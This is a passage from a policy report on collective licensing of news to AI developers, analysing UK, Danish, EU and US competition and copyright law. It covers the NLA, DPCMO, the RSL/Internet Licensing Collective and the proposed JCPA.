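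The CLA's opt-in rule goes beyond a right to withdraw and helps under competition law. Newton-Rex told the Lords committee that when he ran an opt-out scheme at an AI company, fewer than 10% of those who could opt out did so. A licence that included every publisher by default would probably keep nearly all of them, and so cover much more of the market than one that publishers have to join.

#### The Copyright Tribunal

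The Copyright Tribunal settles disputes over collective licences. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a customer that considers a collective scheme unreasonable can refer it to the tribunal, which can confirm or change the terms. The tribunal must consider what the same collecting body charges other customers in similar circumstances, so that the body does not discriminate unreasonably between them.

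The Copyright Tribunal can review fees only in schemes that cover the works of several owners. OpenAI could probably challenge the fee in an NLA scheme for AI developers, but it could not ask the tribunal to reduce the price the Guardian charges for its own journalism. A publisher that expects to get more than the tribunal would consider reasonable therefore has a good reason to sell its licences alone.

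#### The dispute with Meltwater

The NLA's dispute with Meltwater shows how these controls work. Meltwater searches news websites for words its clients choose, then sends them headlines, short extracts and links. In 2009 the NLA planned to charge both Meltwater and its clients for this. Meltwater, supported by the Public Relations Consultants Association, referred the scheme to the Copyright Tribunal. The NLA went to the High Court to establish that the clients needed licences.

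The High Court and the Court of Appeal agreed with the NLA. In 2012 the tribunal accepted that the NLA could charge clients as well as Meltwater, but set lower fees than the NLA wanted. The Supreme Court held in 2013 that people do not need a licence merely to view a web page, because the copies their computers make are temporary. The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed this in 2014. Clients who received Meltwater's reports by email still needed a licence, since an email stays on the computer until someone deletes it. According to *NLA Media Access Limited web end user licence*, a page on the government's website, clients of media monitoring firms generally need a licence today.

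The tribunal gave Meltwater a way to reduce a joint price without proving that the newspapers had broken competition law. An AI developer would have the same option but might find it too slow. The Meltwater litigation lasted about five years, and the courts spent much of that time deciding which acts needed a licence. AI developers and publishers also disagree about which acts need a licence, and a collective licensing body cannot settle that by publishing a price list.

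### When a joint price helps the buyer

Joint selling can lower the price of complements, which a buyer needs together, but it raises the price of substitutes.

Suppose two fictional publishers, Albion and Beacon, sell their archives to AI developers, and supplying another customer costs them nothing. If the total price of the two archives is *P* million pounds, the share of developers willing to pay it is 1 − *P*. Half of them would buy at £500,000, and none at £1 million.

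In the first case, each developer needs both archives. The Albion charges *a* and the Beacon charges *b*, so the Albion's income per potential customer is *a*(1 − *a* − *b*). Its best price is (1 − *b*)/2, and the Beacon's is likewise (1 − *a*)/2. Both conditions hold only when each paper charges 1/3, for a total of 2/3. A joint seller charging *P* for both archives would earn *P*(1 − *P*) per potential customer, which is highest when *P* is 1/2.

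When the Albion raises its price, some developers give up on both archives, so the Beacon loses income too. The Albion ignores that loss when it sets its price alone, but a joint seller takes it into account and so sets a lower price. The French economist Augustin Cournot described this effect in 1838, using the example of copper and zinc, which brass makers need together.

If customers need only one of the two archives, the archives compete on price. When the Albion charges £500,000, the Beacon can win every customer by charging slightly less. The Albion then undercuts the Beacon, and this continues until the price reaches zero. A joint seller faces no such competition and charges 1/2.

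| What the developer needs | Who sells | Total price | Share of developers that buy | Publishers' combined income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both archives | Each paper separately | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| Both archives | A joint seller | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Either archive | Each paper separately | 0 | All | 0 |
| Either archive | A joint seller | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The publishers earn more from joint selling in both cases, so their support for it does not show that it would benefit anyone else. The developers' view is more informative because they gain in one case and lose in the other.

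The freedom to sell alone also has different effects in the two cases. Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole examined this for patents in *Efficient Patent Pools* (2004). If developers need both archives, separate sales do not threaten the joint licence, because buying the two separately would cost more. If either archive would be enough, the Albion can offer its own for £490,000 and take the joint seller's customers. The Beacon would then respond with an even lower price.

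Publishers' freedom to sell licences individually is a safeguard only if they use it. Two newspapers that have just agreed a joint price know they would lose money by starting a price war. The CMA is therefore right not to treat this freedom as a defence in itself.

The model leaves out the cost of making deals. If 100 developers each wanted a licence from each of 4,500 publishers, they would need 450,000 contracts. A collective licensing body would reduce that to 4,600, one for each developer and publisher. This saving doesn't depend on whether the archives are complements or substitutes, but publishers could get much of it by using a standard contract and a shared payment system, without setting a joint price.

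### Training and grounding

The NLA's traditional business is close to the case where the buyer needs both archives. A company that wants to know everything the press has written about it cannot replace a critical article in the Telegraph with a different one in the Guardian.

AI training resembles this case in some ways, because the developer of a large model wants a lot of varied text, but the developer does not strictly need any one newspaper. A model trained on nine national newspapers would probably lose little without the tenth, so the tenth could not demand a very high price. Joint selling would therefore save the developer less than the economic model suggests. The argument is more convincing for thousands of specialist magazines, which may be worth little to a developer individually but a lot as a collection.

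For grounding, the two archives are usually closer to substitutes, because one accurate report can often replace another. A joint price would stop the AI company from saving money by choosing the cheaper archive.

One publisher's archive cannot always substitute for another's. An AI assistant needs both papers to compare how the Guardian and the Telegraph covered the Budget, and no other publisher can replace an exclusive investigation on the day it appears. The same archive can be a complement for one question and a substitute for another, so the CMA would have to look at how AI systems typically use the news. Usage reports of the kind SPUR wants could provide the evidence.

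The market seems to be moving towards uses such as grounding, for which a joint price is harder to defend. Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 AI licensing deals, finds that training is becoming less common in them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). The CLA's generative AI licence covers both training and grounding. It would be easier to defend under competition law if the CLA charged a joint price for training on small publishers' archives and let each publisher set its own price for grounding.

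## Denmark: a whole news industry negotiating as one

One organisation, the Danish Press Publications' Collective Management Organisation (DPCMO), negotiates with AI companies for almost every newspaper, magazine and broadcaster in Denmark. Publishers founded it on 2 July 2021. It has 37 members, including the public broadcaster DR and the magazine company Bonnier Publications, according to *Sag nr. 126* (2025), a ruling by Denmark's copyright licensing tribunal, Ophavsretslicensnævnet. DPCMO's chief executive, Rønde (2025), says it represents 99% of the Danish news industry.

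The original targets were Google and Facebook. Barsoe's *Danish media firms join forces to seek payment deal with Facebook, Google* described the project as Europe's first collective attempt to pursue claims against the technology giants. In May 2024 DPCMO's mandate grew to cover text and data mining by AI companies.

### The copyright rules behind the joint licence

Danish law gives press publishers a right to control how online services copy and display their publications, separate from the copyright of the journalists who wrote the articles. The right comes from Article 15 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive and lasts for two years after the end of the year of publication.

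Denmark combined this right with an extended collective licence. An approved organisation signs for its members, but the licence also covers publishers and authors who never joined. DPCMO told LinkedIn in 2022 that it represented 97% of Danish press publishers and could therefore license the work of all of them. Any publisher or author can opt out, and an individual deal takes precedence over the collective one.

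If DPCMO and an online service cannot agree, either can ask the tribunal whether DPCMO's terms are unreasonable, and the tribunal can set the fee. However, *Kommenteret høringsnotat over ændring til ophavsretsloven* (Kulturministeriet, 2021), the culture ministry's response to a consultation on the law, confirms that the tribunal cannot force either side into a licence. The culture minister can also appoint a mediator, but a company can refuse to take part.

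Companies that use the works must give a collecting body the information it needs to collect and distribute the fees. If they have not agreed on a format, the company must use the body's own format unless that would be unreasonable. SPUR's tracking standard is voluntary, but if DPCMO adopted it, this rule could make it compulsory for AI companies that license Danish news. The tribunal would have to consider the company's size and capacity, which might spare a small developer from reporting every event in real time.

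### The competition authority's objections

The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority criticised the extended licence in its consultation response, before parliament passed it. It objected to letting one organisation negotiate for all publishers in every case. The authority said the ministry had not shown that separate contracts would be burdensome enough to justify suspending competition. It was also concerned that small Danish platforms would face the same united publishers as Google. At a minimum, it wanted to limit joint bargaining to talks with large "gatekeeper" platforms.

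Denmark's Ministry of Culture kept the licence open to services of every size. It replied that the scheme was voluntary, that publishers could still sign individual deals, and that any collecting body would need the ministry's approval. This only partly answers the objection, because the right to opt out helps a publisher that wants to compete but does little for a start-up if all the publishers prefer to stay in the scheme.

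Alex Vanopslagh, a member of parliament, asked the culture minister, Joy Mogensen, whether a common pricing model would amount to an illegal cartel. Mogensen answered that Danish competition law does not apply to restrictions that necessarily follow from public regulation (Kulturministeriet, 2021). This exception is in section 2 of the Danish Competition Act (Retsinformation, *Bekendtgørelse af konkurrenceloven*). Mogensen added that the tribunal should take competition into account when it judges whether terms are reasonable.

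Danish publishers do not have a general right to bargain together. Danske Medier (2023), the publishers' trade association, regretted that a proposal for such a right had not won enough support. Danish law therefore protects DPCMO's agreements only if they fall within the copyright scheme.

### What DPCMO has achieved

DPCMO has done much better with search engines than with social networks or the largest AI developers, according to Rønde and the Reuters Institute.

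| Company | Result |
|---|---|
| Google, Bing, Yahoo, DuckDuckGo, Ecosia and Qwant | Interim licences for extracts in search results |
| Upday, Axel Springer's news app | Agreement reached |
| ProRata, an AI search company | Agreement to create a Danish chatbot that uses only licensed content |
| Apple | Refused a licence for Apple News and, after a complaint to the police, made the app unavailable in Denmark |
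| Meta and TikTok | Refused mediation and arbitration |
| LinkedIn | Won at the tribunal; DPCMO then turned to the courts |
| OpenAI | Refused mediation; DPCMO is suing |

#### Google

Danske Medier called the Google agreement groundbreaking and said it would not exist without collective bargaining. But the search licences remain interim because DPCMO and Google still disagree about what the content is worth. In late 2024 Google hid Danish news from 1% of its users in Denmark in an experiment (Danske Medier, *Medierne besvarer spørgsmål, mens Googles eksperiment fortsætter*, 2024). Such a test can help Google estimate how much it would lose without the news, and publishers have no equivalent way to measure that, even when they negotiate together.

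#### LinkedIn

DPCMO asked the tribunal, Ophavsretslicensnævnet, to make LinkedIn hand over data on its use of Danish news and pay at least 5% of its revenue, with a minimum of 10 million kroner (a little over £1 million) a year. The tribunal accepted that LinkedIn did not use the articles itself, although its users shared them. Danish law extends platforms' liability for uploads to cover press publishers' rights, but the tribunal thought this probably went further than the EU directive allowed. It rejected both claims in June 2025, about 20 months after DPCMO had filed them, without deciding whether the fee was reasonable.

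*LinkedIn faces copyright lawsuit from Danish media group* (Preiss, 2025) reported in September that the publishers were taking LinkedIn to court and now also accused it of using their content to train AI.

#### OpenAI

DPCMO announced the OpenAI case on 1 July 2025, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Danish publishers sue OpenAI after failing to strike rights deal*, although the Reuters Institute dates the announcement of both court cases to February 2026. The fuller statement came on 27 February 2026, the day after SPUR's launch. Rønde (2026) wrote in *A united Danish media industry takes OpenAI to court* that OpenAI had trained its models on Danish journalism until at least the summer of 2024, and that publishers could not opt out until at least the summer of 2023.

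Denmark did not introduce the EU's exception for text and data mining until the summer of 2023, so DPCMO can argue that the exception did not cover earlier copying. DPCMO also objects to ChatGPT reproducing its members' content in answers.

Rønde says OpenAI declined to negotiate meaningfully and refused to meet a mediator the culture minister appointed in February 2025. OpenAI said it had held direct talks with DPCMO, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Is Sued In Denmark For Allegedly Using Content For Training*. No court appears to have ruled in the OpenAI or LinkedIn case by early December 2026.

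Other collecting bodies are suing too. Taylor Wessing's *AI & Copyright Case Tracker* lists a November 2025 Munich decision in the German music body GEMA's case against OpenAI, with an appeal pending. A collecting body can spread the cost of such a case over many members, most of whom could not afford to sue OpenAI alone.

### Whether unity has paid off

No Danish news organisation has a deal with OpenAI, while the Guardian, the Financial Times and Le Monde each signed their own. The Norwegian publisher Schibsted also signed alone, and its agreement expires in the new year, according to *Schibsted går inn i styret i internasjonal KI-koalisjon* (Aarli-Grøndalen, 2026). In April 2024, DPCMO threatened to sue OpenAI unless the company made a group deal instead of separate ones. This approach has probably delayed a deal for at least one large Danish publisher.

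It is less clear that the rest of the industry has lost anything. Madhav Chinnappa, a consultant who used to work at Google, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI seems to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. Without DPCMO, one Danish company might have had a contract while the other 36 members got nothing.

Suppose OpenAI would pay the largest Danish publisher 20 million kroner a year for its own licence, or all the publishers together 60 million a year for a joint one (both figures are invented). Over six years, the largest publisher's own licence would bring in 120 million. If holding out for the joint licence took three years, the industry would earn 180 million in the remaining three. But if the largest publisher's share was 30%, it would get 54 million instead of 120 million. If holding out took four years, the industry would earn 120 million, no more than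 the largest publisher could have earned alone.

The largest members therefore bear most of the burden of negotiating jointly, while small publishers get most of the benefit. This may be a fair bargain if it keeps local newspapers in business, but there is no evidence yet that joint negotiation has raised what large AI developers pay. The evidence from search is better, since DPCMO has at least obtained licences there. Even so, *Publicismen er presset*, an opinion article that several Danish publishers published in June 2025, complained that things had got worse since DPCMO's founding.

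The ProRata deal shows that a collective can help publishers without setting a price for their work. ProRata usually shares half of the advertising revenue from its answers among the publishers whose content it used. If the Danish chatbot follows this model, each publisher will earn more when its articles are more useful than its rivals', so some competition between them will remain.

### How Article 101 applies to DPCMO

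Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is the EU's version of the Chapter I prohibition. It covers the same kinds of coordination when they may affect trade between member states, and its exemption has the same four conditions as section 9 of the UK's Competition Act.

Article 101 applies to DR when it licenses content, just as the UK rule applies to the BBC. An agreement covering a whole member state can normally affect trade between states, and DPCMO negotiates with companies based outside Denmark, such as LinkedIn's Irish subsidiary. The demand for 5% of LinkedIn's revenue was a joint price set by competing sellers, which competition law would normally treat as a restriction by object.

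The minister's answer to Vanopslagh does not settle the matter, because a Danish statute cannot override an EU treaty. The Court of Justice held in *Ladbroke Racing* (1997) that businesses escape the prohibition only if national law requires their conduct or leaves them no room to compete. Danish law does neither. The ministry defended the scheme by saying that publishers could opt out and sign individual deals, but those freedoms make it harder to argue that the law forced them to act together.

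DPCMO's better defence is the *Tournier* ruling on French music licences, in which the court accepted that collective management of copyright can be legitimate. The 2019 directive also allows extended collective licences where individual licensing is so impractical that it is unlikely.

That argument is strong for the thousands of journalists and photographers whose work the licence also covers, but weaker for the publishers. Separate licences between six AI developers and all 37 members would take only 222 contracts. DPCMO would have to explain why that was impractical. The competition authority had already found the ministry's evidence on this point inadequate.

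The exemption might not cover the joint price either, because it applies only if the parties cannot eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products. If DPCMO represents 99% of the industry, an AI developer that wants Danish news has almost no other supplier. Individual licences would address much of this concern if members actually sold them. Members would be in a much worse position if they had promised one another to refuse separate offers from OpenAI, because nothing in the copyright scheme requires such a promise.

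Neither the European Commission nor the Danish competition authority appears to have challenged DPCMO under Article 101. The Commission might well be reluctant to challenge a body that a government approved under an EU directive. That makes a case unlikely, but a company that DPCMO sues could still raise Article 101 in its defence.

### Why EU law also matters to SPUR

SPUR's members include Mediahuis of Belgium, CMA Media of France and Bonnier News of Sweden. Article 101 applies to agreements they carry out in the EU, even those made at a meeting in London. It also applies to the British members when they license journalism for use in the EU. The Commission and the UK's CMA could each investigate the same conversation about prices and impose a fine.

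Schibsted joined SPUR's board on 30 November 2026. Norway is outside the EU, but the agreement that links it to the EU's single market contains the same prohibition. Aarli-Grøndalen quotes Gard Steiro, who runs Schibsted's news business, as saying the company will keep its independence in commercial decisions. That independence will soon matter, because the company has to decide whether to seek a new deal with OpenAI while it sits on a board with the Guardian and the Associated Press.

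Bonnier is connected to both organisations, since Bonnier Publications belongs to DPCMO and is part of the same Swedish group as Bonnier News. SPUR's members can safely discuss DPCMO's 5% demand because the tribunal made it public. But Bonnier should not let anyone who knows the figures DPCMO is seeking from AI companies in private take part in SPUR's discussions of pricing methods.

SPUR cannot rely on the Danish ministry's approval of DPCMO, because the approval covers only DPCMO's own licences for Danish publications. SPUR's tracking standard, however, would probably fare much the same under EU law as under UK law. The Commission's 2023 guidelines contain the same four conditions as the CMA's soft safe harbour, so SPUR's limits on who can take part would be a weakness under both.

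### Differences between EU and UK law

A British version of DPCMO would lack some of the original's legal basis. The UK left the EU without adopting the Article 15 right, so British publishers must rely on ordinary copyright when a search engine shows extracts from their articles. UK regulations have allowed extended collective licences since 2014, but no newspaper scheme appears to use them. A British body would also need separate authorisation to license the work of publishers that had not joined.

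The two competition regimes may also diverge, because EU rulings made after 2020 do not bind British courts. For now, the two prohibitions are worded so similarly that a joint price would face much the same objections under UK law as under EU law.

The UK Parliament can override the Chapter I prohibition, a power the Danish parliament lacks over Article 101. This difference is the most likely to change the outcome, because a British statute could give publishers firmer permission to bargain together than DPCMO has. But the statute would protect them only under UK law, so SPUR's members would still have to comply with Article 101 when they sold licences in the EU.

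## The United States: the RSL Collective and the proposed antitrust exemption

American publishers have tried two ways of dealing collectively with AI companies. Some have joined an organisation that sells a joint licence under existing antitrust law. Others have asked Congress for an exemption from that law, which would let them bargain together and withhold their articles from a platform that refuses to pay. US law also matters directly to SPUR, because several of its members are American, as are most of the AI companies the members want as customers.

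### From a website file to a blanket licence

Really Simple Licensing (RSL), the format that the Guardian and the Associated Press endorse, lets a website state its terms in a file that crawlers can read. Robots.txt gives a publisher little choice beyond admitting or blocking a crawler. According to RSL Collective's *The RSL 1.0 Standard*, a submission to the House of Lords in January 2026, an RSL file can set different terms for training, AI summaries and ordinary search. Terms can also vary by country and between commercial and educational users. A newspaper could therefore stay in search results, charge for use in AI answers and let universities use its archive for free.

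The same file can offer the website's content through the RSL Collective, a non-profit collective licensing body that launched in September 2025. In a sample file from the Collective, the publisher permits all AI uses and gives the web address of the Collective's standard licence. An AI company can then buy one blanket licence, at one price, for all the content that members have opted in. The Reuters Institute reported that members can withdraw specific content at any time or stay out of a licence with a particular company. They can also sell licences themselves. The Collective told WAN-IFRA (2026) that an AI company would need one deal instead of 100,000.

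Doug Leeds, a co-founder, said in spring 2026 that the Collective had about 1,500 media organisations as members, including the Guardian and the Associated Press. But in January the Collective had given almost the same figure for supporters of the RSL format, some of which are technology companies. Some of the 1,500 may therefore use the format without having agreed to sell through the Collective. The Guardian could be one of them, since its chief strategy officer has argued against collective licensing.

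### Yahoo's licence

The blanket licence was not yet active in the spring. Schwartz (2026) reported in *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* that the organisation relaunched in November as the Internet Licensing Collective (ILC), with more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms. Its first customer is Yahoo, which will pay for content that its AI search tool, Scout, uses in answers.

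Yahoo pays a blanket fee that depends on revenue, according to *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026). Leeds would not disclose the amount. He said linking the fee to revenue lets new companies enter the market and pay more as they grow.

The ILC divides the money according to how Scout uses each publisher's work. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026) quotes an example in which a publisher earns less when an AI product only checks a fact against its article than the Associated Press does when the product displays AP's detailed election results and credits AP. The ILC's rules take account of retrieval, grounding, display and credit, which closely match the events in SPUR's tracking standard. SPUR's reports could therefore supply the counts that a body like the ILC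 needs to divide its income.

Yahoo, the first customer, was unusually likely to sign because it helped to develop the RSL format and publishes a great deal of content itself. Its decision is therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI or Google would sign. On the day Yahoo's deal became public, the analytics firm Mather Economics estimated that publishers could receive 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue through collective licensing. That estimate comes from an economic model. Yahoo's fee is the only one known to exist, and it is still secret, so nobody outside the deal can compare it with the estimate.

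### The Bria template

The News/Media Alliance, the trade body that wrote to Common Crawl in April, took a different approach in March 2026 by arranging a template deal with Bria, a generative AI developer. Under a template deal, the association agrees terms with the AI company once, and each publisher then decides whether to sign its own contract.

The News/Media Alliance's *AI Licensing 101 Handout* (2025) also describes licensing agents, which represent publishers for a set fee, such as 10%, without acquiring an interest in their work. A publisher that uses a template delegates less than one that uses an agent or a collective licensing body, because it can remain the seller.

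The template saves lawyers' time but does not give Bria immediate access to thousands of publications, so any common price in it is harder to justify than the price of a blanket licence. In its favour, the template concerns a single buyer, which agreed to it, and publishers can refuse it. Members would run a much greater antitrust risk if they promised one another not to offer Bria, or anyone else, better terms.

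### Price-fixing and the blanket licence

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. US courts treat some of these, including ordinary price-fixing, as illegal "per se", so a claimant does not have to prove that they harmed competition. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

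These categories resemble restrictions by object and by effect in UK law, except that in the UK even a price-fixing agreement can, at least in principle, qualify for exemption under section 9. An agreement that is illegal per se in the US cannot be justified in this way, so the outcome for publishers there depends heavily on which category a court chooses.

The main legal authority comes from ASCAP and BMI, which each sell blanket licences for the songs of many writers and publishers. The US Department of Justice sued both in 1941, arguing that they charged arbitrary prices through an illegal pool of copyrights, according to the Kernochan Center's *Kernochan Symposium 2024*. Both accepted court orders that still restrict how they operate, and a federal court can set their fees if they cannot agree on them with a customer.

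The television network CBS later argued that the blanket licence was price-fixing because it set a single price for the work of competing songwriters. In *Broadcast Music, Inc. v Columbia Broadcasting System, Inc.* (1979), usually called *BMI v CBS*, the Supreme Court held that the licence was not illegal per se. Many music users need quick access to songs they have not chosen in advance, and thousands of separate contracts would be slow and expensive. The court reasoned that a blanket licence was to some extent a different product, which no individual songwriter could offer, and that somebody had to set a price for it. The court also gave weight to the fact that songwriters could still license their own work. The following year, an appeals court ruled against CBS because CBS had not proved that it could not buy rights directly.

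As with a radio station, nobody can predict exactly which material an AI search tool such as Scout will need. That depends on what a user asks, and the answer might be on any of thousands of websites. The ILC can therefore argue quite convincingly that immediate access to all of them is a new product.

Other parts of the comparison help the ILC less. As under the *Tournier* ruling on French music licences, its case is weaker for large publishers that can negotiate alone and where usage records make separate prices practical. And no court supervises the ILC's fees. A US court would probably apply the rule of reason to the ILC, but might not approve everything it does.

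If the ILC licensed the Guardian's articles for use in the UK, the Chapter I prohibition would apply as well. *BMI v CBS* does not bind British courts, so the ILC would have to rely on *Tournier* or the section 9 exemption.

### When the freedom to license separately is real

In *BMI v CBS*, the freedom to license separately gave the buyer an alternative to the joint price. Separate licensing is an alternative only if it can save the buyer money, which depends on how the collective licensing body calculates its fee.

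Suppose an AI search company earns $100 million a year and pays 15% of it, or $15 million, to a collective. The collective pays $300,000 of that to the Albion, one of the fictional newspapers from earlier examples. The Albion then offers the company a direct licence for $200,000.

| How the collective treats a direct licence | Paid to the collective | Paid to the Albion directly | Company's total cost |
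|---|---|---|---|
| No direct licence | $15m | None | $15m |
| It deducts the Albion's share from its fee | $14.7m | $200,000 | $14.9m |
| It charges the same fee as before | $15m | $200,000 | $15.2m |

The company would accept the Albion's offer only if the collective reduced its fee. Otherwise it would pay twice for the same articles, and the Albion's freedom to compete would have little practical value. The ILC does not appear to have said whether Yahoo's fee falls when Yahoo signs a direct deal. A clear promise to reduce the fee in that case would strengthen the ILC's defence.

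Courts also look at whether a collective discourages its members from selling alone. In *Meredith Corp. v SESAC* (2014), a federal court in New York refused to dismiss television stations' main claims against SESAC, a smaller music-licensing organisation. The stations had evidence that SESAC's contracts with important songwriters penalised direct licensing.

X, the social network, has raised a similar issue in a lawsuit against music publishers. It accuses the publishers of refusing to deal with it independently so that they can obtain inflated prices through industry-wide licences, according to Bloomberg Government's *X's Antitrust Suit Targets Common Music-Industry Copyright Moves*. The publishers reply that their trade association followed a standard procedure under copyright law when it sent X notices demanding that it remove infringing material. Dan Lifschitz, a music lawyer, doubted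 that X had a valid claim, but John Newman, an antitrust professor, thought the procedure's legal basis would not necessarily protect the publishers.

A trade body can help news publishers enforce their copyright, but the legal risk rises sharply if the publishers also agree to sell only as a group. X directed its attack at that kind of agreement, though its claims are only allegations.

### How US law reaches SPUR

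The Associated Press is a founding member of SPUR, and The New York Times joined in October. Section 1 could have applied to SPUR even without these American members. In *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v California* (1993), the Supreme Court allowed claims against London reinsurers over conduct in London that allegedly affected the American insurance market. British publishers that met in London and agreed what to charge OpenAI for use in the US could face a similar claim.

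American members make a US antitrust claim easier to bring. US courts have clear authority over The New York Times and can order it to hand over emails or provide witnesses. An American AI company could sue at home, where successful antitrust claimants normally receive three times their losses. The Department of Justice can also prosecute price-fixing as a crime, and the executives responsible can go to prison.

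SPUR could not use the defence that worked in *BMI v CBS*, because it does not sell a licence. If its members agreed a fee, they would be fixing the price of articles that each already sells alone. In *Arizona v Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), the Supreme Court found that doctors broke the law by agreeing maximum fees. It distinguished them from ASCAP and BMI because the doctors were not selling a new joint product. SPUR avoids many legal problems by not being a collective licensing organisation, but it therefore lacks the best available justification for a common price.

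SPUR's tracking standard is much safer, since US courts usually judge technical standards under the rule of reason. A 2004 US law also limits a standards body's liability for antitrust damages to actual losses if it registers with the authorities, but its procedures must be open and balance the interests of those affected. SPUR would struggle to qualify while only publishers can become full members. That restriction also weakens its claim to the UK's soft safe harbour.

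The Associated Press also appears on the RSL Collective's list of members. If the AP learns what fee the ILC is seeking from an AI company, its representatives should not reveal the figure at a SPUR meeting.

### The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act

The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act (JCPA) would have temporarily exempted certain publishers from antitrust law. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it in March 2023 with supporters from both parties. The details below come from the version that the Senate Judiciary Committee sent to the full Senate that July (U.S. Senate, *Journalism Competition and Preservation Act of 2023*, 2023).

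That bill lapsed in January 2025, when Congress's term ended without passing it. Lobbyists had tried in two successive years to attach the JCPA to an annual defence bill, and in 2025 they were preparing another campaign, according to *Is the JCPA Coming Back?* by Public Knowledge, an American group that opposes the measure. No version appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any bill the current Congress has not passed will lapse when its term ends in January 2027.

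#### Who could join

Two or more news organisations could form a "joint negotiation entity". They would first have to announce it and give others 60 days to apply. They could limit membership to publishers or to broadcasters, but could not exclude anyone because of its size or views. Each member would have one vote.

To qualify for the proposed exemption, a publisher had to have a mainly US audience, use professional journalists, update its content weekly and have a process for correcting errors. It could have no more than 1,500 full-time employees. It also needed editorial revenue of at least $100,000 a year, unless a charity owned it or it had an established periodical with a registered serial number. Broadcasters needed a US licence but had no staff limit. Television networks could not join.

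A US exemption with these rules would have done little for SPUR because it would have excluded most of SPUR's leading members. The Telegraph's audience is mainly British, the BBC and Sky News are not US-licensed stations, and The New York Times has far more than 1,500 employees.

#### What members could negotiate

Members could negotiate the price and terms of a platform's "access" to their content, which the bill defined as acquiring, crawling or indexing it. Both sides would have to negotiate in good faith and support their offers with data. A platform could not reduce its offer to reflect the traffic it sends publishers.

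The exemption did not cover how a platform displays, ranks, promotes or labels content. This would be a serious limitation in dealings with AI companies, because publishers want credit and visible links as well as money. The RSL Collective promises to negotiate both royalties and attribution. Under the bill, publishers that jointly discussed how prominently ChatGPT should credit their articles could lose their protection for that discussion.

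The parties would have to send their agreements to the US competition authorities, including the Federal Trade Commission, which would publish them. Publication would help outsiders judge whether the law was working. But it would also let competing publishers see what a platform had agreed to pay, information that SPUR's members should not share under UK law.

#### Joint withholding

Once the group had notified a platform that it wanted to negotiate, its members could jointly deny the platform access to their content. The platform could not retaliate by removing members from its search index or ranking them lower. Without the exemption, such a refusal would be the kind of collective boycott that US and UK publishers have good reason to avoid.

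#### Arbitration

If the parties had not agreed after 180 days, a group made up only of publishers could demand arbitration. A group that included broadcasters could bargain and withhold content, but could not require arbitration.

Each side would submit a final offer, and three arbitrators would have to choose one without changing it. Suppose the publishers ask for $100 million a year and the platform offers $20 million. If the panel thinks $50 million is fair, it will probably choose the platform's offer, which is closer. The publishers could have won by asking for $75 million. Both sides therefore have a reason to make moderate offers.

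A panel could decide a little over eight months after negotiations began, less than half the time the Danish tribunal took in the LinkedIn case, and its decision would last at least five years. The bill also included rules for dividing the money, with 65% of the distribution based on the share of each publisher's budget spent on journalists.

The exemption would have expired after six years, though it would still have protected agreements made during that time.

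#### Whether it covered AI companies

The bill covers online platforms with at least 50 million monthly users in the US. The platform must also have at least a billion monthly users worldwide, or its owner must have US sales or a market capitalisation above $550 billion. The bill does not mention generative AI.

Google clearly qualifies, and ChatGPT appears to have enough users. A smaller AI search company such as Perplexity probably does not qualify. Market capitalisation is also an awkward test for young AI companies, because many are not listed on a stock exchange. The law might not cover such a company even if it were one of the biggest buyers of news.

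A platform must also aggregate, display, provide or distribute publishers' content, or direct users to it. Digital assistants that do this are included. An assistant that summarises news and links to the source fits the definition fairly well, but a developer that only trains a model on articles, without showing them to anyone, probably does not.

The bill is less clear about whether a company that meets the definition would have to bargain over training. "Acquiring" content could easily include copying it to train a model, and supporters of the bill have read it that way, but Public Knowledge disagrees. The text supports the broader reading at least as well as the narrower one. If Congress revived the bill, it would need to settle the issue, because courts could otherwise spend years on it.

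### The case that dominant buyers underpay

Supporters of an exemption argue that publishers do not face an ordinary competitive market. Singh and Scott Morton's *A Roadmap for a Monopolization Case Against Google* describes Google as a monopsonist, a buyer with market power. Publishers depend on Google for readers, so they cannot easily refuse its terms. According to the paper, Google made inclusion in its search index conditional on publishers letting it use the same pages for AI without payment.

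Copyright alone may not solve this. After the EU gave press publishers new rights in 2019, Google stopped showing extracts from their articles unless the publishers allowed it free of charge. Most agreed, because each feared losing readers to competitors that accepted. The French competition authority later got Google to commit to negotiating.

Singh and Scott Morton conclude that limited collective bargaining is a plausible remedy. They compare it to existing US exemptions for labour unions and farm cooperatives, which let small sellers bargain with a powerful buyer. But their proposal is much narrower than the JCPA:

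| | Singh and Scott Morton | The 2023 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A court order after a case against Google | An Act of Congress |
| Buyers | Google | Any platform that passes the size tests |
| Subject | AI training and grounding | Price and terms of access to content |
| Size of each group | For example, 15% to 20% of relevant content, traffic or search visibility | No limit |

The limit on size is the most important difference. Several groups would have to compete for members, and Google could reach agreement with one while still negotiating with another. Groups might also have different priorities, with sports publishers caring most about grounding and recipe sites more about training. The range is close to the CMA's 15% guide for joint sellers. A group that included most of SPUR's British founders would probably be too large.

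Singh and Scott Morton are much less enthusiastic about a single organisation for the whole industry, which is roughly what Denmark has. They think it would create a second monopoly instead of restoring competition, and that large publishers could use it to serve their own interests. They also warn that Google would have finished training on years of articles before such an organisation could start work. This concern applies less to grounding, because AI assistants need new articles to answer questions about recent events.

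They also consider letting a court set the price, as it can for ASCAP and BMI. This would protect small publishers that have no bargaining power, but the court would need to understand a fast-changing market and update its rates often.

Their evidence is mostly about Google. OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft also buy news, and a publisher can block OpenAI's crawler without disappearing from Google's search results. A general exemption for bargaining with AI companies would therefore need evidence that those other buyers also have market power.

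### Objections to an exemption

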